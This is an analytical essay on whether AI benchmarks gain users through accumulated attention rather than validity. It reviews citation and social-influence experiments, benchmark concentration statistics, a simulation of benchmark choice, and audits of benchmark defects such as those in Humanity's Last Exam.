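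The experimenters also deliberately ignored merit, whereas people outside an experiment may not. National Geographic pointed out in its report on the study that early advantages might normally go to better work, in which case reinforcement would amplify small differences in quality.

The petition result was the weakest of the four, and van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tested it again in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Among people who signed only one of the petitions, those that began with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 new ones, while those that began with 59 gained 0.81. The trend was statistically significant but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more. It was not significant when the researchers included people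 who had signed several petitions, one of whom had signed 321.

This experiment tested only one form of reinforcement, the effect of seeing that strangers had already signed. None of the petitions had enough signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, and the initial signers did not share them with friends. Appearing on that list and being shared among friends could both make reinforcement much stronger on the site as a whole.

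Undeserved early praise can have a more lasting effect on ratings than undeserved early criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave a false positive or negative vote to some of more than 100,000 comments on one website. The false positive votes attracted more positive votes. The false negative votes attracted more votes of both kinds, and the extra positive votes roughly cancelled out the negative ones.

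### Papers whose authors became famous later

Scientific papers are harder to experiment on than petitions because researchers can't assign fame at random. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012; published in a journal in 2014) instead studied leading scientists who were appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. The appointment brings prestige, money and good students, all of which could improve a scientist's later papers. The study therefore concentrated on papers published before the appointment, whose quality could no longer change.

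They paired each of these papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize in the same fields but had not received the appointment. The two papers came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had almost the same citation history up to that point. This produced 3,636 pairs. If readers had cited papers purely on their merits, the two papers in a pair should have kept gaining citations at about the same rate.

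Across all the pairs, the newly appointed scientists' papers gained only slightly more citations than the matched papers, and the difference soon shrank. Papers at least two years old at the time of the appointment showed no clear gain in the main comparison. Papers published in the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, compared with an average total of 68 for the matched papers. That is enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

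A cruder comparison would have made fame look more important. When the team compared papers published after the appointment and matched the scientists only on their earlier records, the appointed scientists' papers had about 12% more citations. When the team also required the compared papers to come from the same journal, this gap shrank by more than a third. In a study that measures how good an author is, but not how good each paper is, an effect of quality may therefore look like an effect of fame.

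The effect was larger where readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality. The following estimates are for papers from the year before the appointment.

| How the team divided the papers | Extra citations a year where quality was harder to judge | Extra citations a year where it was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Less cited or more cited journal | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Newer or older topic | 2.3 | 0.8 (not significant) |
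| More or fewer references to other fields | 3.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Here too, the appointment helped less cited scientists more, bringing them 2.9 extra citations a year per paper, compared with about 0.3 for scientists who were already highly cited.

The study relied on matching, which is weaker than random assignment. The match was weakest for papers published only a year before the appointment, where the effect was strongest. These papers had short citation records, so two could look alike and still differ in promise, which the selection committee may have noticed. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the extra citations came from members of the scientific elite, who sit on such committees, and found that very few did. This makes it less likely that committee members produced the effect through their own citations, but they could still have recognised good papers early.

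On the other hand, the design could understate the total effect of fame. It excluded any gain from the money and students that an appointment brings, and it compared eminent scientists with others who were nearly as eminent.

Azoulay and colleagues also describe a natural experiment by Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack that does not depend on matching. Engineers send proposals for internet standards to the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose announcements sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." more or less at random. Hiding a famous author's name reduced the chance that people downloaded a proposal, compared with hiding an unknown author's name. This is evidence that fame affects which proposals engineers open, but it does not show that fame affects which ones they adopt.

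### Whether citations track reliability

None of these experiments measured whether the successful items were sound. Replication is a more direct test, in which other researchers repeat a study to see whether the published result appears again. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. It counted a result as replicated if the repeat study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

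The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Publication of the failed replications did not significantly change the gap, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Yet the weak results could be spotted in advance, because experts who bet on which results would hold up before the replications took place were fairly accurate. The papers they trusted less also had more citations.

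Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors relax their standards when a result is interesting. If so, the more interesting published papers tend to be less reliable, and they also attract more citations. In citation models, these papers have high fitness for a reason other than being right. Reinforcement may widen the citation gap, but we can't tell from the data, since a striking result would attract citations even if nobody looked at citation counts.

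The size of the gap depends on the sample. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, while an earlier analysis by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in the psychology project alone. The replications are also an imperfect measure of reliability, because they usually repeated one result from a paper, and not always the main one. The evidence that reliable papers don't get more citations is stronger than the evidence that unreliable papers generally do. Some warnings do affect citation counts, since retracted papers are cited significantly less.

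In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) followed one medical claim through the literature to see how it became accepted. The claim was that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages those muscles. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and traced the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

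Ten papers contained the main experimental evidence for and against the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, an average of about 50 each, while the six critical papers averaged about two. The supportive papers weren't obviously better, and Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in them. The laboratory's reputation didn't explain the difference either, because it had also produced two of the critical papers.

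The four supportive papers owed much of their prominence to review articles, which contained no new data. Later authors cited the reviews as support, and the reviews cited mainly those four papers. Four reviews by the same research group lie on 95% of the citation chains that run from paper to paper. Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every paper that supported the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the resulting network.

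Greenberg describes in detail how attention can become separated from evidence, but he studied one claim in one small field, which he chose himself, so his results cannot show how common such distortion is. He also classified the citations himself, with a colleague checking 17% of the papers. The mechanism differs from pure cumulative advantage because authors cited papers that agreed with them as well as papers that others had cited, so a critical paper with many early citations might still have been ignored.

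### What would have to hold for benchmarks

The experiments show that success can lead to more success without any difference in merit, but the effect ranges from large on Kickstarter to almost nothing for petitions. Social influence had a larger effect when people sampled few songs, and fame had a larger effect when a paper's quality was hard to judge. Validity seems similarly hard to judge. Someone who runs a benchmark will soon notice broken code, but may never learn that the test measures the wrong ability. Desai and colleagues had to compare dozens of benchmarks to check for this. A developer who tries dozens of benchmarks before choosing is more like the participants who listened to many songs, and should depend less on popularity.

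Early prominence would also have to be partly independent of validity, for example if a well-known laboratory's name or a striking result attracted the first users. The replication evidence suggests that expert judgement alone does not stop doubtful results from becoming prominent, because experts could identify such results and the field still cited them more than others.

Reinforcement must also continue after a benchmark is established. The Kickstarter experiments mainly showed the value of a first donation, and the appointment did little for scientists who were already highly cited. If benchmarks are similar, attention could explain why only some become known, but it would not explain well why one has several hundred uses and another has 50.

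Reinforcement would have to affect whether developers adopt a benchmark, as well as whether they notice it. Downloading a song or citing a paper takes little effort, while running a benchmark takes computing power and staff time, and a published score may embarrass the developer. The added effort and risk might make developers choose more carefully, or might make a familiar benchmark seem safer.

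Even a randomised experiment could be misleading if it gave some benchmarks extra early users, because those users would publish scores that made the benchmarks more useful for comparison. To isolate the effect of attention, the experimenters would have to make benchmarks more visible without adding scores, for example by placing randomly chosen ones near the top of a catalogue.

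## How unequally AI benchmarks are used

The evidence on benchmark use is mostly observational. Researchers count how many papers use each benchmark and measure how uneven the counts are. These counts can be used to test the first premise of the argument from attention, that prominence is very unequal, but they are weaker evidence about what causes the inequality.

### Two measures of concentration

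The Gini coefficient compares every pair of benchmarks. If benchmark *i* has *x*ᵢ uses and the average over *n* benchmarks is *x̄*, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of the benchmarks' shares of all uses:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The HHI can never be lower than 1/*n*, its value when all the shares are equal. It also can't be lower than the square of the largest share.

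The Gini coefficient and the HHI can disagree widely. Four benchmarks with 1, 1, 2 and 16 uses have a Gini coefficient of 0.575 and an HHI of 0.655. In a field made of 100 copies of this pattern, 100 benchmarks have 16 uses each, so none is dominant. The Gini coefficient is still 0.575, but the HHI falls to about 0.007. A high Gini coefficient therefore means that many benchmarks get little use, but there may be no clear leader.

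*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, the survey with the Gini coefficient of 0.51, describes a real case of this. The three most popular of its 401 benchmarks account for only 10.6% of 1,046 evaluations, so the HHI is at most about 0.035. Of 143 papers, 50 used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

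Part of that 0.51 would arise by chance. The benchmarks averaged 2.6 evaluations each. If they were identical and researchers picked among them at random, those with at least one use would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.29. If they also arrived one at a time, so that older ones had longer to collect uses, the figure would be

$$G = \frac{\mu - 1}{2\mu - 1}$$

where μ is the average number of uses. This gives 0.38 for the geospatial benchmarks, and it stays below 0.5 however large the average becomes. The survey's margin of error runs from 0.47 to 0.55, so something besides chance and age seems to be at work, but the excess is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

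### Papers with Code, 2015 to 2022

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) published the first large study of how unequally AI benchmarks are used, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers with Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers, datasets and results maintained by volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers. Of the 4,384 datasets they found there in June 2021, 3,760 had fewer than five recorded uses, while eight had more than 500. The eight included ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SQuAD (reading comprehension questions).

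Koch and colleagues also measured how unequally datasets were used within 133 research communities, each working on one broad task such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. In 2020 the median community had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. Adjusting for each community's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was weaker in language research, where the estimate also depended on how they specified the statistical model. They left out datasets that only their creators had used, so inequality among all published datasets was probably greater.

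They also found that communities often used datasets made for other tasks instead of those made for their own. In the median community, 57.8% of dataset uses involved a dataset created for another task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and only 27.4% in language research. Purpose-built datasets made up 62.5% of the different datasets in use in the median community, so a lack of them doesn't explain the pattern. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers using a dataset designed for that task.

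We would expect borrowing on this scale if researchers preferred well-known datasets to suitable ones, but there are other possible explanations. Large datasets are expensive to build and sometimes depend on private data, so a community may have no good alternative. Researchers sometimes add new labels to an old dataset, which can make it suitable for the new task, and the catalogue didn't distinguish this from borrowing the dataset unchanged. Koch and colleagues also point out that a community needs to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good.

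"Reduced, Reused and Recycled" suggests that a Matthew effect favours successful benchmarks and the elite institutions that introduce them. The paper didn't test for this effect, and its figures on institutions don't show whether it exists. It credited each dataset to its last author's institution, and twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Prestige could explain this, but so could the money and staff needed to build a large dataset.

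*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott and colleagues, used the same catalogue a year later and better tests the role of age. Overall, the top 10% of language datasets had as many papers as all the others combined, as did the top 5% in computer vision. Because older datasets had had years to accumulate papers, Ott and colleagues repeated the count for datasets whose first recorded results were from 2018. In this group, the top 22% of language datasets matched the rest, as did the top 21% of vision datasets. Age therefore accounts for a good part of the inequality, but far from all of it.

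Ott and colleagues looked for differences in merit between datasets of the same age by comparing 20 of the most used datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least used.

| Trait | Most used | Least used |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers | 14 | 2 |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |
| Median number of component benchmarks | 2 | 1 |
| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
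| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

All the differences except the one for competitions were statistically significant, but the samples were small and the causes are uncertain. A dataset that appears in more papers has more chances to appear in papers on different tasks, so versatility could result from popularity. A leaderboard may attract users, or it may be a sign that the creators put more work into the whole project. Affiliation is ambiguous in the same way as author reputation in Chu and colleagues' data on safety benchmarks.

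Many benchmarks were barely used. Only 51% of the 3,765 in the study had results from at least three different dates. This resembles the Kickstarter experiments, in which the biggest difference was between having no donors and having one.

Other benchmarks became less useful after a promising start. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores from 654 benchmarks by the shape of their curves. In 460 the record rose steadily, in 378 it climbed early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before jumping. A flat curve can mean that models have reached the highest achievable score, that the technology has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest. Papers that used a benchmark still count toward its total after its record stops moving, so lifetime counts can overstate how much its lead over other benchmarks matters today.

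Both studies depend on what the catalogue recorded. Its software treated a paper as using a dataset if the name appeared several times in the text, a looser criterion than reporting a score. Koch and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping cases where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. They also found that the catalogue contained 58.9% of papers from ten leading conferences, but that these papers had 89.3% of the citations.

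Ott and colleagues checked how completely Papers with Code covered record-setting results by reading a random sample of 365 papers that cited one of 20 datasets. Few of the papers reported any results on the dataset they cited, which shows that citations are a poor measure of adoption, and only 14 reported a new record score. That rate implied about 291 record-setting papers among all those citing the datasets, and Papers with Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%. If the missing papers were mainly obscure ones that used obscure benchmarks, Papers with Code made benchmark use look more unequal than it was.

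### After Papers with Code

Nobody can extend these measurements with newer data from Papers with Code, because its continuous record has ended. Coursera, an online education company, reports that the site shut down in July 2025 and that its data remains public. However, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables, task leaderboards and links between papers and independent code among the things that are not fully recoverable. Other researchers can still repeat the analyses by Koch and colleagues and by Ott and colleagues, because both groups worked from downloaded copies and published their processed data.

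In May 2026 an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched a successor to PapersWithCode under the same name. A week later it held about 3,000 evaluation results, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026). He began with the models that the company's own software library supports, so a count of benchmarks on the new site would partly reflect which models he had added so far.

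*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository of evaluation results covering 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models. It includes some results that never appeared in a paper, so it is closer to a record of adoption. But contributors can import whole leaderboards at once, so thousands of results may reflect one operator's choice of benchmarks rather than the choices of thousands of researchers.

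In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, which trains models on networks such as linked web pages. In an older group of datasets in this field, including Texas, Cornell and Squirrel, linked items tend to belong to different categories. These datasets are small, and some of the test data has leaked into the training data. On several of them, a plain neural network that ignores the links does as well as methods designed to use them. In 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, none of the graph methods beat the best known score of such a neural network. Cornell scores are therefore poor evidence that a method has learned anything from a graph.

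Better replacements have been available since 2023, but 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five major groups of graph datasets used the flawed group, making it the second most popular of the five. Ritzert calls the trend alarming. The datasets became more popular despite their flaws, which fits the third premise, that adoption responds only weakly to validity. Past prominence did not guarantee future use either, since another old collection, from TU Dortmund, became less popular over the same period. It would be hard to explain by reinforcement alone why one old group rose while the other fell.

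### Authority among institutions

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez went beyond counting papers in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They took 248 benchmarks for language models from a registry run by the company Evidently AI, as it stood in June 2025. Of these, 134 met their requirement of a public paper, code and data under an open licence. They gathered citation counts and GitHub stars, and had a language model identify each author's institution at the time of the paper. The "authority" of a benchmark *b* with *c* citations and *s* stars is

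$$a_b = \log(1 + c_b) + 0.25\log(1 + s_b)$$

The formula splits this score equally among the institutions that contributed to the benchmark. An institution's own authority is the sum of its portions:

$$A_i = \sum_{b \in B_i} \frac{a_b}{n_b}$$

Here *B*ᵢ is the set of benchmarks with an author from institution *i*, and *n* is the number of institutions behind each one.

Because the measure uses natural logarithms, a benchmark's popularity affects its score surprisingly little. A benchmark with 10,000 citations and 10,000 stars scores about 11.5, while one with ten citations and no stars scores about 2.4. A laboratory that publishes five such obscure benchmarks on its own therefore has more authority than one that publishes a single famous one. The measure is better at identifying institutions that produce many benchmarks than those whose benchmarks are widely used.

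Cebrian and colleagues report that the leading institution holds 31% of all authority and the next two hold 9.4% and 8.3%. The top ten hold more than 60%, while over 300 of the 424 institutions have less than 0.1% each. The reported Gini coefficient is 0.89. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over evaluation is more concentrated than the production of AI models, where the most prolific producer accounts for about 17% of 418 models.

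These figures are inconsistent. The leading institution's 31% share alone adds 0.31², or 0.096, to the HHI, and the next two institutions raise the minimum to 0.112, but Cebrian and colleagues report an HHI of only 0.042 for institutions. If 0.042 is right, the leading institution can have at most about 20% of all authority. That is close to the top model producer's 17%, so most of the contrast between the two disappears.

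The Gini coefficients raise a similar problem. In the text, 0.89 is the coefficient for institutional authority, but a chart of how many benchmarks each country produced has a coefficient of 0.889. The match could be a coincidence, or one number may have ended up in both places. A separate table of "benchmark authority" starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.675 and an HHI of 0.020, which don't match the other figures. Going by its heading, the table may describe benchmarks instead of institutions, but Cebrian and colleagues use it to support their general conclusion about concentration without specifying which.

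That table is still useful for judging the effect of age. When the team divided each benchmark's authority by its age, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.675 to 0.578. Counting only recent attention, or giving older attention less weight, left it between 0.585 and 0.648. Most of the inequality therefore remained after every adjustment, as it did when Ott and colleagues compared datasets from a single year. But dividing by age replaced about three of the top ten benchmarks, so age affected which benchmarks ranked highest more than it affected the overall inequality.

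Authority was also a poor predictor of which benchmarks evaluators run. Only three of the 20 benchmarks with the most authority were among the core tests of HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite. These were MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Cebrian and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the fact that authority reflects current attention, while HELM's designers deliberately chose a broad range of tests.

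Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge other limits in their data. Requiring open code and an open licence favours well-documented projects in English. About a quarter of the benchmarks lacked structured records of their authors' institutions, and an institution listed under different names could still be counted more than once. The estimated trend for benchmarks was a fall in concentration of roughly 14% a year, but it was not statistically significant. Koch and colleagues, in contrast, found a rise up to 2020.

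### A simulation of benchmark choice

To explore what might cause concentration, Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation in which evaluators arrive one at a time. With probability γ, a new arrival publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise the evaluator picks an existing one with probability

$$P_i = \frac{A_i^{\alpha}\, e^{-\beta O_i}}{\sum_j A_j^{\alpha}\, e^{-\beta O_j}}$$

In the simulation, *A* is a benchmark's accumulated authority and *O* is its "over-fit debt", which represents how tired evaluators are of a test that developers have learned to game. Each time a benchmark is chosen, its *A* and *O* both increase by 1, while the debts of the other benchmarks shrink slightly. The exponent α sets the strength of reinforcement and β sets the penalty for overuse.

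Suppose one benchmark has an authority of 100 and a debt of 10, a second has an authority of 25 and no debt, and a new one has an authority of 1 and no debt. Cebrian and colleagues fixed α at 1.5, and the largest penalty they tried was 0.05. With these values, the first benchmark's weight is 100 to the power 1.5, or 1,000, multiplied by *e* to the power −0.5, which makes about 607. The second has a weight of 125 and the third a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total of 733 gives chances of about 83%, 17% and 0.1%. Even after the penalty, the first benchmark is nearly five times as likely to be chosen as the second, though it has only four times the authority.

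Cebrian and colleagues built this preference for the leader into the model. They set the exponent at 1.5, which is superlinear and so makes reinforcement strong, and did not estimate it from benchmark data. Evidence on scientific citations points to a value of about 1 or a little less. The simulation could show that strong reinforcement can produce concentration, but it can't show that real evaluators behave this way.

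They ran 10,000 steps for each combination of entry rate and penalty. With almost no new benchmarks, the HHI was close to 1 whatever the penalty. They report that the HHI dropped below 0.2 once the entry rate reached about 1 in 10,000, and stayed low almost regardless of the penalty. They conclude that even a very low rate of new benchmarks breaks up concentration.

The arithmetic makes this hard to accept. With *n* benchmarks, the HHI can't be lower than 1/*n*, so a value below 0.2 requires at least six. An entry rate of 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 steps adds one benchmark on average. Cebrian and colleagues don't say how many benchmarks there were at the start. If there was one, a typical run would end with two and an HHI of at least 0.5, and the chance of adding the five needed to reach six would be about 0.4%.

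Starting with many benchmarks doesn't make the result plausible. For the HHI to be near 1 without new entries, a single benchmark must already have taken almost all the uses, and one newcomer would then have to end its dominance. If the newcomer arrives halfway through a run, when the leader has an authority of 5,000, and there is no penalty, the newcomer has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being chosen at the next step. Its chance of being chosen at all before the run ends is below 1%.

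The theory of superlinear attachment raises the same doubt. In those models, a new item arrives with every new link, thousands of times as often as in the simulation, and one item still ends up with nearly all the links. New entries alone therefore can't prevent domination when reinforcement is that strong.

The penalty that the study found relatively unimportant can prevent this. When a leader has an authority of 500 and a debt of 500, a newcomer with an authority of 1 and no debt has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being chosen next if there is no penalty. With β at 0.02, the newcomer's chance is about two in three, and at 0.05 it is practically certain to be chosen. A leader with an authority and debt of 5,000 loses its advantage over a newcomer once β exceeds about 0.003. Most of the range that Cebrian and colleagues tested, from 0 to 0.05, is above that level, which may be why changing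 the penalty seemed to make so little difference.

If the simulation began with one benchmark, its results are easy to explain. The fatigue penalty shifts uses from the leading benchmark to the others, and the entry rate determines how many others there are. If no second benchmark enters, every use goes to the first, so the HHI stays at 1 however strong the penalty is.

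## Whether better benchmarks are adopted more

The simulation by Cebrian and colleagues has no term for quality, so it can't test the third premise of the argument from attention, that adoption responds only weakly to validity. A direct test would measure how valid each benchmark is and how many people run it. No published study appears to have regressed adoption on measured validity. Researchers have instead compared popularity with traits that are easier to measure, such as working code, or counted defects without looking at popularity. Developers' reactions to public criticism of well-known benchmarks provide some further evidence.

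### Fame, working code and citations

Chu and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether better benchmarks are adopted more. They looked for traits associated with popularity among 31 safety benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks, from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes) and hallucination (false statements presented as fact).

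Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the code for each benchmark, and gave up if it didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging. When their results differed, the team kept the more favourable one. The team also used two standard programs to rate the code for errors, complexity and style. It measured popularity by citations per day since release, leaving out authors' citations of their own work.

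| Trait | Relation to citations per day |
|---|---|
| h-index of the most prominent author | Rank correlation of 0.71 |
| Code that runs, against no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Code that runs without changes, against no accessible code | Higher (p = 0.005) |
| Code that needs changes, against no accessible code | No significant difference |
| Coding standards and upkeep | No significant correlation |
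| Involvement of a company | No significant difference (p = 0.834) |
| Formal publication | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |

Here *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the trait had no real relation to citations.

The study found that benchmarks with working code get more citations than those with no accessible code. It found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks whose code runs and those whose code doesn't, but only about three of the 31 benchmarks had scripts that wouldn't run, which is too few for a useful comparison. The study therefore doesn't show that researchers avoid benchmarks with broken code.

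The lack of a significant correlation with coding standards is also weak evidence. Only 27 of the benchmarks had a public repository. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant in a single test, and the team used a stricter threshold because it ran many tests. It could easily have missed a moderate preference for well-written code.

None of these traits makes a benchmark valid. Suppose a jailbreak benchmark counts every reply that doesn't open with an apology as a successful attack. Its code might run at the first attempt and get top marks for style, but it would still count a jailbreak if a model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with harmless, unrelated text. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for the benchmarks' scientific quality, and that the field has no widely accepted way to measure it on a large scale.

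Citations are also a weak proxy for use, as Ott and colleagues found in their sample of citing papers. Citations and use may differ even more for safety benchmarks, because a paper about jailbreaks can cite a jailbreak benchmark just to show that the problem exists. If an author's fame mainly attracts background citations like these, it could correlate strongly with citations but hardly at all with use.

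Famous authors' benchmarks may also be better in ways the study didn't measure. Experienced researchers may choose better questions and have the money to hire better reviewers. Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the top author's h-index and code quality, so famous authors don't seem to win citations by writing tidier code. But this result is little evidence about whether their benchmarks measure the right thing.

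Simple arithmetic shows how much work unseen merit would have to do. Suppose that fame has no effect of its own, that citations depend on merit, and that famous authors tend to produce better benchmarks. If these relations are roughly linear, then

$$r_{FC} = r_{FM} \times r_{MC}$$

where *F* is fame, *C* is citations and *M* is merit. For the product to be 0.71, neither correlation on the right can be below 0.71, and if they are equal, each must be about 0.84. Fame would have to be an excellent guide to merit, and merit an excellent predictor of citations. This seems unlikely, so something other than merit probably brings famous authors extra citations. But a sample of 31 leaves a wide margin of error, and the true correlation could be as low as about 0.5. Two correlations of 0.7 would then be enough.

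The extra factor may be a first-mover advantage rather than fame itself. Research on the safety of language models was new, and well-known groups may have published the first benchmarks. Dividing citations by age doesn't remove this advantage, because first movers gain citations at a faster rate. In the study of Howard Hughes investigators, fame also looked more important in a cruder comparison than in a comparison of papers from the same journal.

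Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 safety researchers to check their findings. The respondents broadly agreed that authors, institutions and location are associated with adoption, and most expected a benchmark to come with at least a small working example. The survey shows what researchers believe about their field, but not how they choose benchmarks.

### How common validity defects are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that many benchmarks have weaknesses that could undermine their validity, so adopters' indifference to validity may do harm. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then examined how each benchmark turns a concept into a score. GSM8K, for example, is meant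 to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems and is scored by counting exact matches with the answer key.

Weaknesses were common at every step. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 21% of the benchmarks required a particular output format, so a model could fail on formatting despite having the right answer. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

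Just over half of the papers (53%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to measure. The reviewers set a low standard for this evidence, accepting authors' suggestions that their design better reflected what users want. About 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is a first step towards checking convergent validity.

AIME 2025 was the most popular benchmark in the announcements that Baack and colleagues collected. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues use it as an example, and point out that scores on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. This weakness matters if a developer presents the score as a measure of general mathematical ability, but much less if the claim is about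 competition problems.

The review's findings are themselves uncertain. Pairs of experts read 46 of the 445 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The experts also recorded only what the papers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its authors never checked, and some benchmarks with supporting evidence will still be invalid.

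*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier assessment, seems at first to support the third premise more directly. It scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, giving 15 points for fully meeting a criterion and none for ignoring it. The widely used MMLU had the lowest average, 5.5, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce the original results, and 14 had neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty.

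But these scores measure benchmark quality in a broad sense. Reuel and colleagues say that assessing construct validity was beyond their scope because it would need experts in each subject. They also weighted every criterion equally, so listing a contact person counted as much as defining the ability being tested. MMLU's low score therefore casts doubt on its upkeep and documentation, and only indirectly on what it measures.

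The popularity ranking has since changed. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, was second in Baack and colleagues' data for 2025, and MMLU was tenth. We would expect this if developers preferred the better benchmark, but MMLU was also several years older and too easy for the best models by then.

Neither assessment allows a proper comparison between defects and popularity. Bean and colleagues recorded how researchers build benchmarks, but not how often others use them. Reuel and colleagues deliberately favoured commonly used benchmarks, so their sample contains few obscure ones to compare them with. Someone could match the 445 papers Bean and colleagues reviewed to later citations or uses, but several of the most prominent benchmarks would be missing. HLE appeared after the period the review covers, and AIME did not begin as a research paper.

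A list of famous benchmarks with defects would not show whether better benchmarks are adopted more, because defects are so common. Suppose 16% of benchmarks report statistical tests, as in Bean and colleagues' review, and adopters are twice as likely to choose a benchmark if it does. Those benchmarks would then get 32 of every 116 adoptions, or about 28%. The other 72% would go to benchmarks without statistical tests, even though adopters preferred benchmarks with them.

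Famous benchmarks also attract more scrutiny, so their defects are more likely to be found. According to Desai and colleagues, scores on the bias test BBQ track reasoning more closely than they track other measures of bias. This shows that a widely reported benchmark can fail a validity check, but not that popular benchmarks fail more often than obscure ones.

### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

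If developers care about validity, they should use a benchmark less after learning that it has serious flaws. FutureHouse's July 2025 audit disputed about 29% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. This is a useful case because the criticism was specific and public.

The organisers filtered out questions that leading models could answer. This probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions usually pass the filter. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, plus all 5 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

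Contributors also had a reason to write questions that models would fail, since they were competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers then spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

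Baack and colleagues concluded that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity because more than 60% of HLE's mentions in 2025 came after the audit. That conclusion depends on what share would have come after the audit if mentions had been spread evenly over time. HLE came out on 24 January, and news of the audit appeared around 24 July, so 160 of the 341 days from its release to the end of the year, or 47%, came after the audit. Using any other day in July as the dividing line gives a share between 45% and 54%.

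However, a new benchmark will probably get fewer mentions in its early months, because developers first have to notice it and run it. Different assumptions about this delay give very different baselines.

| How mentions would have arrived without the audit | Share expected after 24 July |
|---|---|
| At a constant rate from 24 January | 47% |
| At a constant rate from 1 April | 58% |
| At a constant rate from 1 May | 66% |
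| At a rate rising steadily from zero on 24 January | 72% |

The reported share is above the first baseline. If the share was exactly 60%, HLE had about 1.7 times as many mentions per day after the audit as before. The criticism didn't stop HLE from spreading, but it may have slowed it. If the rate would otherwise have risen steadily all year, the audit could have prevented about 40% of the mentions HLE would have received afterward, and the later period would still have had 60% of the total.

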